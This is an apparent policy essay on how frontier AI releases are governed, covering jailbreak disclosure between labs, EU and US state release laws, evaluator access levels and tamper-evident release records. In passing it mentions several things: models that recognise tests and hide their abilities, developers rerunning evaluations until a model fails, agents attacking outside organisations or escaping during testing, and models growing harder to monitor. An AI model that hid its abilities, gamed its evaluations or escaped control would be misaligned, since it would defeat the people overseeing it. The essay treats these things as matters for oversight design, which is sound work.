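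Outside researchers face stricter limits on sharing what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic pay people who find ways to make their models help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on both companies' models has no clear permission to report it to the second company. The agreements protect the public while a flaw is unfixed, but Anthropic's also covers flaws it has already fixed. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model without these terms, and researchers who use it may report the same jailbreak to other developers.

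Labs also need to agree on how serious a jailbreak is, because one company may give its top rating to a flaw that another barely considers a problem. Anthropic has published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and its Glasswing partners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade each report and notify every affected lab at once. Software companies have had a similar service since 1988, when a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University began passing reports of flaws to the companies affected. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has both direct experience of the subject and a professional interest in it.

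### The cryptography findings of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide how to handle findings that affected almost all internet users. News reports at the time covered two sets of results that are easy to confuse.

On 30 November, Anthropic reported that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical and didn't affect today's encryption, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

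The other set of findings remains secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that already protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies described them as unrelated to the results Anthropic had published, and credited only their own researchers. Google supported the call for stronger encryption, but nobody has publicly named it as a source of the findings.

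The companies reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the NSA told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to stronger encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that an official declined to name the companies. The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other technology companies publicly backed the government's advice.

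The joint statement doesn't mention whether, or when, OpenAI and Anthropic told each other about their findings before they went to the government. By 5 December they were coordinating in public. Since both had reported to the same government, officials may have been the first to realise that two labs had found similar problems.

OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and restricted access to the findings. Anthropic had been more open about an earlier result, an attack on HAWK, a candidate digital signature scheme. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company told the scheme's designers in June, gave advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners, and then published full papers. The difference is reasonable because designers can change or drop a candidate scheme before many people depend on it,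 but replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and a published method would help attackers in the meantime.

Officials tried to convey urgency without causing panic. The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". The same day, it joined CISA and the National Cyber Director's office in saying that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. CNA reports that the White House repeated that assessment on 3 December, after officials met six AI companies.

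Both assessments can be right. Spies can copy encrypted data now and read it years later, once they can break the encryption, so information that must stay secret for a long time is already at risk. But the reassuring sentence is narrower than it sounds, because it would still be true if someone could attack a few targets today. The companies went slightly further, saying in their own statement that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

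Without details, many people could only guess how bad the news was. Caputo and colleagues report that even security experts struggled to interpret the warnings, and that bitcoin fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. The coordinated statements of 5 December were partly an attempt to clear up this confusion, and one US official added that people didn't need to hoard food.

The warnings led organisations to act. OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward the deadline for upgrading their systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. Cloudflare moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 "based on new information", according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. American and British authorities had previously aimed for the start of 2031. Even a vague warning was useful because organisations can follow the advice to upgrade without knowing how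 the attack works.

Secrecy may not last long. If two labs found weaknesses independently within a few months, a third could too, and the joint statement concedes that American labs are not the only ones doing research. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but these safeguards won't restrain anyone who runs another developer's open model.

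### Trade secrets, distillation and delay

Rivals could cooperate more easily on the cryptography findings than on most safety problems, because both companies depend on the same encryption and neither could gain much by keeping the other's systems vulnerable. Sharing models or detailed test methods is riskier, because a model's answers can help a competitor train its own, and the test methods can show how a lab trains its models.

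Testing a rival's model can look much like distillation. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic averaged its misuse scores over about 1,000 conversations in which the tested model replied 16 times, plus 250 longer ones with about 40 replies each. This produced about 26,000 replies, many of them on unusual and difficult subjects. A provider can reduce the risk of distillation by limiting a tester to an agreed number of requests, keeping logs and banning the use of the answers in training, but it still has to trust a competitor to follow those terms.

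After OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but before they published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude because it believed OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Separating safety testing from commercial use lets labs continue to examine each other's models during a dispute.

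Distillation by outsiders gives American labs a reason to cooperate. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory about "industrial-scale" distillation of American models by Chinese companies. A company that loses its accounts with one lab can open new ones with another, so each lab would benefit from knowing what the others have detected.

Giving a rival lab a say in the release decision creates a harder problem, because the rival can gain by objecting. Suppose a tester finds a weakness that is probably minor. A neutral reviewer would weigh the small chance of harm against the drawbacks of a month's delay, but a competitor isn't hurt by the delay and may win customers during it. It could ask for the delay in good faith and still be too cautious. Two labs that regularly test each other might instead go easy on each other's models to keep their own launches on time.

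A developer can use a rival's knowledge without giving it this power. The rival could submit its findings by a fixed date, with enough detail for a government testing body to repeat the test, and the developer could reply in writing. The rival would then lose some credibility if it raised a false alarm, and there would be a record if the developer ignored a real problem.

### What antitrust law allows

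Antitrust law also limits what labs can agree on. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that lose a private antitrust lawsuit may have to pay three times the damage they caused. Antitrust lawyers therefore tend to be nervous when rivals meet to discuss their products, even if the subject is safety.

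The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats for defensive purposes. It does not protect price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans. These exceptions are a useful guide to antitrust risk even where the Act doesn't apply.

| What rival labs share | Antitrust risk | Reason |
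|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak and how to block it | Low | It describes a hazard and reveals little about business plans |
| Test methods and severity scales | Low | Each lab still decides what to do with the results |
| Results for a model already on sale | Low to moderate | Customers may benefit, but labs should not use the results to agree on sales terms |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | Moderate | They can reveal what a competitor will soon offer |
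| Launch dates and development plans | High | Rivals could use them to avoid competing |
| Prices, costs and customer lists | High | Rivals could use them to keep prices up or divide the market |
| An agreement to delay releases | High | Customers lose products that would otherwise have competed |

An agreement between competitors can violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers should be barred from bidding against each other on price because price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous work. Labs that agreed not to train past a common limit, such as the perplexity limit OpenAI has proposed, might face a similar objection, because they would be agreeing not to improve their products. If Congress set the limit, the labs would be obeying a law instead of making a private deal.

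A lab can still postpone its own launch after hearing a rival's warning, provided it decides alone. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement mostly covers items in the safer half of the table. Warnings about unreleased models are the difficult cases, because a rival may need to know the release date to judge how urgent the danger is. A government body or the Forum could pass on the warning without the commercial details.

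The 2015 Act concerns attacks on computer systems, so it may not cover a jailbreak that makes a model give advice about biological weapons. Congress also passed the Act for only ten years, and when that term ended in 2025, it began extending it for months at a time. Labs therefore have some reason to want clearer protection.

### Trading antitrust protection for open weights

The leading labs have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would shield specified kinds of cooperation from antitrust liability. They want to work together on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models by Chinese companies. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that any lab claiming this protection should have to publish the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

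The think tank is mainly concerned that developers around the world now build on Chinese open models. In the year to February 2026, these accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 36.5% for American models. American companies publish weights irregularly, so a business that builds on one of their models can't count on a successor. A release schedule would help, and competition among companies that host open models would keep prices low. The public would also get something in return for letting powerful competitors cooperate.

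The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that few models would qualify. Each would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and different enough from a lab's best product to avoid giving away valuable secrets. As open models improve, a release that can compete with them will also need more dangerous abilities, at least in hacking.

A schedule can also create pressure to approve a model for release. If a lab misses its date because its model fails the evaluation, Congress would have to decide whether the lab keeps its antitrust protection in the meantime. The threat of losing that protection gives the lab, and perhaps the evaluator, a reason to find the model safe. But if the lab keeps the protection, it could go on cooperating with its rivals for years while its models repeatedly failed.

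The trade would also be much harder for some labs to accept than others. Nvidia already publishes weights and could agree easily, while Anthropic sells only hosted access and would have to change its business. If Anthropic refused, it would have no new protection when it warned rivals about a jailbreak or a stolen account, although its warnings may be among the most useful. Congress could avoid this by protecting narrow safety warnings without conditions and asking for open weights only in return for broader cooperation, such as joint action against distillation.

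## What the law requires before release

Lawmakers regulating model releases have to decide which models to cover, what developers must do before release, who sees the results, and whether an official can stop the launch. The table compares these decisions in the three laws that most directly affect release.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
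| Trigger for the strictest duties | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the European Commission | More than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Close to California's |
| Before release | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Publish a safety framework |
| Who sees the results | The Commission; the public sometimes gets a summary | The public; the state also gets some risk assessments | The public and a state office |
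| Can an authority stop the release? | Yes, in urgent cases with signs of a breach | No | No |

### Which models the EU covers

The EU's AI Act sets basic rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with systemic risk, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. *Article 51*, as posted by the European Commission, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would fall just below that threshold.

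A compute threshold can miss a capable model such as DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training the underlying model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of California's, yet R1 competed with OpenAI's o1. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent abilities or impact, but SB 53 gives California's officials no similar power.

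A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Since developers can estimate compute in advance, the two weeks may start before training does. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but must prove it. Article 52 doesn't require the developer to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

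Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from the stricter rules. The Act exempts developers of some open-source models from keeping technical documents for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, however, models with systemic risk don't qualify for this exemption. The distinction is sensible because openness can replace some paperwork by letting other companies examine the model themselves, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from using a dangerous ability.

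### The Code of Practice

Article 55 places extra duties on developers of systemic-risk models. They must test the models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the risks, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets out. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other attacks.

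These duties are brief, so the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands them into ten commitments. The Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets its duties in another adequate way.

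A signatory first writes a safety and security framework that explains how it will assess risks and decide which are acceptable. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The framework must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek's policy covers much the same areas. The signatory defines its own risk tiers and must include a safety margin that allows for weak testing and for users who get around the safeguards.

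Under the Code's own release gate, signatories promise to release a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must reduce the risks and assess them again, or restrict or withhold the model. But each signatory judges whether the risks are acceptable using criteria it wrote itself.

The developer records the decision in a model report, which explains why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margin is, and what would invalidate that reasoning. The Commission's AI Office gets the full report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter report at launch and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. Officials may therefore see the main safety case only on launch day, and part of it only after the weights are public.

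Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. The article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions. A developer can skip this evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator, though it must then allow for the added uncertainty, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than another model.

To use the second exception, the developer needs a safe reference model that either was on the market before the Code was published or has gone through the full risk process. The developer has to know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, which is easy for its own models and hard for a competitor's closed ones. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the developer must not know of any other difference that would increase the risk.

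The last condition matters most for open weights, because the Code treats how a developer distributes its model as a possible source of risk. A hosted model that is safe only because of its filters is therefore not a suitable reference for an open-weight model.

Signatories don't have to publish a summary of their report on a similarly safe model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. For other models, they publish one only when this is needed to reduce risks. Outsiders may therefore see neither an external evaluation nor the developer's argument for skipping one.

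### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, according to its *Article 92* page. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows testers to request the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would reveal what the testers did. On paper, this is more access than the American review under Executive Order 14409 guarantees, because that review is voluntary.

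According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's *Article 101* page lists the same maximum for refusing access to testers or giving misleading information.

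The implementing regulation adds the power closest to a veto. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs evidence of a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. A model's danger alone doesn't justify an order, although a developer that releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards has probably breached its duty to reduce systemic risks.

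A developer might challenge such an order in court. Articles 92, 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, and under the Act the Commission was to write detailed enforcement procedures. The Act also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the Commission had acted too early.

So far the Commission has mainly asked for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

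In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had attacked other organisations during testing. It later requested more detail, including on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that officials planned formal proceedings against both companies but might wait until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

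The Commission may struggle to check what developers tell it. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify figures such as training compute and test scores.

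### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law specifically about frontier model safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, or who starts training intending to use that many. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

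These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Any developer covered by the law must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. SB 53 counts letting others copy or modify a model as making it available, so open-weight models are not exempt.

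The statute's definition of catastrophic risk limits how far one open model can be used to justify releasing another. A developer can disregard dangerous information only if it is already available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. Lab B therefore can't treat dangerous biology advice as harmless merely because Lab A's open model gives the same advice.

Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The law doesn't require developers to get either office's approval for a model, and it gives neither office the power to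 block one.

Two later California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405 of 2026, deal with outside checks on developers. SB 813 began as a plan to let state-approved private organisations certify models and to give developers that chose certification some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a proposal for a public register of AI auditors. Neither original proposal required developers to get certification or an audit before releasing a model.

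New York came closer to a legal release gate. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have banned large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and made the law more like SB 53. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

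Audits under Illinois's SB 315 begin in 2028, too late to affect the publication of weights in 2027. They could still show that a developer had ignored its own rules, which might make the developer more careful with its next model.

### Whether federal law will override the states

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress. An executive order in December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these steps is a statute. Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of 2 December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States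 Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, a bill covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, could change this. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California and New York laws. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let states keep stronger rules. She had not released the full revised text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Developers therefore have to plan for the state laws as they stand.

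### One model, published in the EU and California

Suppose an American company with revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. The training takes about 6 × 400 billion × 50 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. The company decides to do the training run on 11 January 2027 and plans to publish the weights worldwide on 1 June. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

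The model will pass the EU threshold when training is about 8% complete and California's at about 83%. But the company already knows on 11 January that the model will pass both, so it must notify the Commission by 25 January. If it notifies the Commission on that day, it must finish its EU framework by 22 February. California also requires the company to have a published framework while it is training the model.

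The company then has to test the model as downloaders will receive it. Unless it can show that the model is similarly safe to a suitable reference model, it also needs external evaluators. By 1 June it must give the AI Office its model report and publish its transparency report for California. It can use one set of tests for both reports, but the EU report has to justify the release decision in more detail.

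The duties don't end when the company uploads the file, but it can no longer fulfil some of them in any useful sense.

| Duty | Before the weights are public | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Test for systemic risk (EU) | The result can prevent or delay the release | The company can repeat the tests, but people keep the model whatever the result |
| Reduce systemic risk (EU) | It can retrain the model or keep the weights private | It can publish a safer version; old copies still work |
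| Protect the weights (EU) | It can limit access and guard against theft | The duty ends for this model under the Code |
| Report serious incidents (EU and California) | It can look for them in its own logs | It can report only what it finds out about |
| Publish accurate risk information (California) | It can delay the launch to correct a mistake | It can correct the report, but not undo decisions based on it |
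| Withdraw the model on request (EU) | It can cancel the release | It can delete its own upload, but not other people's copies |

In July, an outside team shows that a week of fine-tuning makes the model far better at attacking power companies. The Commission asks the company to withdraw the model. The company removes the files from its own page the same day, but by then thousands of people have downloaded them and some have posted copies elsewhere.

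The European Commission also can't easily pass responsibility to the people who modify the model, because it treats them as providers only in exceptional cases, according to its *General FAQ*. Its guidelines use a third of the original training compute as an indicator of when a modifier becomes a provider, which for this model would be 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Removing the model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

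If the company had broken the Act, the Commission could fine it up to $60 million (3% of its revenue). California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation (0.05% of its revenue). Either penalty might deter the company from publishing another dangerous model.

### Disclosure without a power to stop

The Commission would have known about this model for 127 days before publication. During that time it could have requested test results, examined the model and perhaps ordered the company to keep the weights private. But the Code doesn't require the company to submit its model report until 1 June, so the Commission would have had to decide to investigate before it had the main evidence. With a few dozen evaluators, it can investigate only a few models this early.

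The EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said companies should not put systems they consider very dangerous on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Act does not automatically prohibit them from doing so. A company can describe a serious danger, argue that its safeguards are sufficient, and launch the model unless the Commission intervenes.

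California requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If the developer promises never to release the weights of a model above a certain threshold, the attorney general can penalise it for breaking that promise. But the threat of a penalty also gives developers a reason to write vague promises. A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could therefore relax a rule, release the weights the same day and explain the change up to 30 days later.

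Under present laws, a developer can comply with every reporting deadline and still publish weights before any official has read its reasons for doing so. A legislature could close much of this gap by requiring developers to submit the full safety case some weeks before they publish weights, and by letting an official extend the wait if the evidence is inadequate. Hosted models could have a shorter wait or none, since the developer can still withdraw them. This rule would delay some harmless open models, and officials could misuse it or take too long.

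## How outsiders can check that the gate was applied

An official who reads a developer's safety case still has to take much of it on trust, because the developer ran most of the tests and judged the results itself. An outsider needs evidence for five claims before relying on the release gate.

| Claim | Evidence | How the evidence can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the released model | A fingerprint of the weights, taken at testing and again at release | Engineers change the filters, instructions or tools, which the fingerprint doesn't cover |
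| Testing drew out the model's full ability | Test methods and transcripts, and a repeat by outsiders with refusals and filters off | The outsiders have too little time, or the model recognises the test and hides its ability |
| Nobody moved the threshold | Dated copies of the threshold and test plan from before the tests | The wording is loose enough to fit any result |
| The developer kept to its access limits | Account logs, checked against the list of approved users | The logs are incomplete, or an approved user shares an account |
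| The decision followed the evidence | A signed decision that lists the results and any objections | Staff write the reasons after managers have already decided |

Outsiders can check little about whether the gate was applied without the developer's help. Anyone can compare dated copies of a published policy, and anyone can test published weights, but only after the release. Customers of a hosted service can't tell which weights file the server is running, and only the developer has the account logs.

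### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of outside access, based on what assessors can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send requests and read replies and reasoning, including from versions without refusals or filters | The model's standing instructions, topics left out of its training data, a summary of internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
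| AL2, grey-box | Also retrain the model on chosen data, and see token probabilities and filter responses | Also a detailed account of the developer's test methods and settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3, white-box | Also examine and alter the model's internal workings | Also full internal test reports, transcripts and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the results |

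The lowest level gives assessors more than ordinary hosted access does, because it includes versions of the model with the safeguards off. But they see only the text the model writes. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, assessors need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If they could also see token probabilities, they could calculate how likely that answer is from a single pass through its text.

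A developer that may publish the weights should offer at least AL2, so that assessors can retrain the model as anyone who downloaded it could. Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could feasibly offer this level now. In open models, white-box methods have exposed harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting missed, but as of January 2026 no outside assessor had tried these methods on a closed model.

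Assessors often get much less time than the table suggests. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, assessors can run existing tests but can rarely build new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

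More time can also reverse a finding. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the US centre's staff at first thought attackers couldn't use the two flaws they had found in ChatGPT Agent, but worked out how to exploit them after further analysis.

None of the three levels includes interviews with staff. Test reports show which results the developer kept, but an employee may know that the team ran the test five times, or that a manager rejected a stricter reading of the threshold. Interviews are therefore most useful for checking whether anyone changed the threshold and whether the decision followed the evidence.

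### Controlled disclosure of test materials

Assessors can't publish everything they see because some test materials could help an attacker or end up in a later model's training data. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose a solution for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would list every safety claim in their paper and choose one of three kinds of disclosure for each.

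With public disclosure, the authors release enough material for anyone to repeat the test, and can make their claim at full strength. With controlled disclosure, a confidential panel examines the material, and the public gets a summary and the panel's verdict. With restricted disclosure, not even the panel sees the material, so the authors may mention the result as background but can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers, which deal with who may see information, these levels require the authors to claim less if they disclose less.

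A claim about a model must also specify exactly which saved version was tested, in what environment, and with which safeguards. A claim about a version with no access to tools, for example, wouldn't cover the same model working as an agent.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer uses results from 2,400 secret prompts to claim that a model is below a weapons threshold. The panel accepts the claim but notes that the automatic grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample. At that rate, people would grade about 190 of the 2,400 answers differently. If the model was within 190 answers of the threshold, the grader's errors could have decided the result, and readers would not have known this without the panel.

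The panel would have five to seven members, drawn from universities, government institutes and independent testing groups. Members would have to stand aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the previous five years or taken the company's money in the previous two. The pilot would review at most five papers per conference cycle, far too few to cover every frontier release. Developers also announce most safety claims in system cards, which no conference reviews. An assessor could still apply the same rule to a system card and refuse to endorse a claim without seeing the evidence.

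### A record for one release

A developer could make later checks much easier by keeping a record that it can't secretly change.

On Friday 2 April, the developer calculates a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the weights, which is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, it has 64 characters however large the file is. Changing even one weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. The developer gives the fingerprint to an outside assessor.

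The same day, the developer files its test plan with the assessor. The plan specifies the threshold, the tools the model will have and the number of attempts. In this case, the model gets 59 attempts at a simulated network attack, and a single success puts it above the threshold. If the plan has to stay secret, the developer can publish a fingerprint of it, as Anthropic does for unpatched software flaws.

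The assessor then has 20 business days, from 5 to 30 April, and receives the results of every run, including the ones the developer abandoned. Otherwise, the developer could repeat the test until the model failed often enough. If a model with a true success rate of 5% takes the whole test ten times and the developer reports only the run with the fewest successes, the chance of reporting no successes rises from about 5% to 39%.

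On 20 April, engineers retrain the model slightly so that it refuses fewer harmless requests. The new version has a different fingerprint, but no one can tell from the fingerprint whether the change was trivial or serious. The plan therefore requires testers to repeat the 59 attempts after any change to the weights, and to run the full evaluation if the model succeeds even once. The new version fails all 59 attempts, so the full evaluation isn't required.

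On 4 May, the executives sign a decision that identifies the new version by its fingerprint, lists the results and safeguards, and includes the assessor's objections with a reply to each. The developer releases the model a week later and starts a new entry in the record for any further change to the weights.

Developers already do parts of this, but rarely as one continuous record.

| Part of the record | Existing practice | Proposed addition |
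|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Websites that host open weights often display one for each large file | Link it to the tests; Vishwarupe and colleagues would give one to the confidential panel |
| Test plan | Companies publish thresholds, often in words | Lodge the number of attempts, tools and pass mark before testing |
| Results sent to an assessor | Outside groups review parts of some developers' risk reports | Send every result, including those from abandoned runs |
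| Signed decision | Companies keep internal approvals and publish a system card | Let the assessor read the decision and record objections |
| Re-test | Some policies call for new tests after large changes or a fixed period | Require a test, specified in advance, after any change to the weights |

Anyone can download published weights and calculate the file's fingerprint. A match with the fingerprint from 20 April shows that the file is the one the developer recorded, but not that anyone tested it properly. The assessor has to confirm that the tests ran on that file, ideally by loading it in person.

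For a hosted model, a fingerprint of the weights is much weaker evidence. Users never receive the file, so someone with access to the servers has to check it. Developers may compress the weights to run the model more cheaply, which changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost identically. They can also change the model's instructions, filters or tools without changing the weights, so the fingerprint stays the same. The record should therefore include separate fingerprints for the compressed version and for the files that control the safeguards.

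Special hardware and cryptographic proofs might eventually let outsiders check a hosted model without seeing its weights. Charnock and colleagues think these tools need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Until such tools exist, someone has to check from inside the company. In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The arrangements that followed differ in important ways.

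| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
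| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's access comes closest to what an outsider would need to check the gate. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. The biosecurity group SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

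OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the projects but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, may come closer to such a check because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

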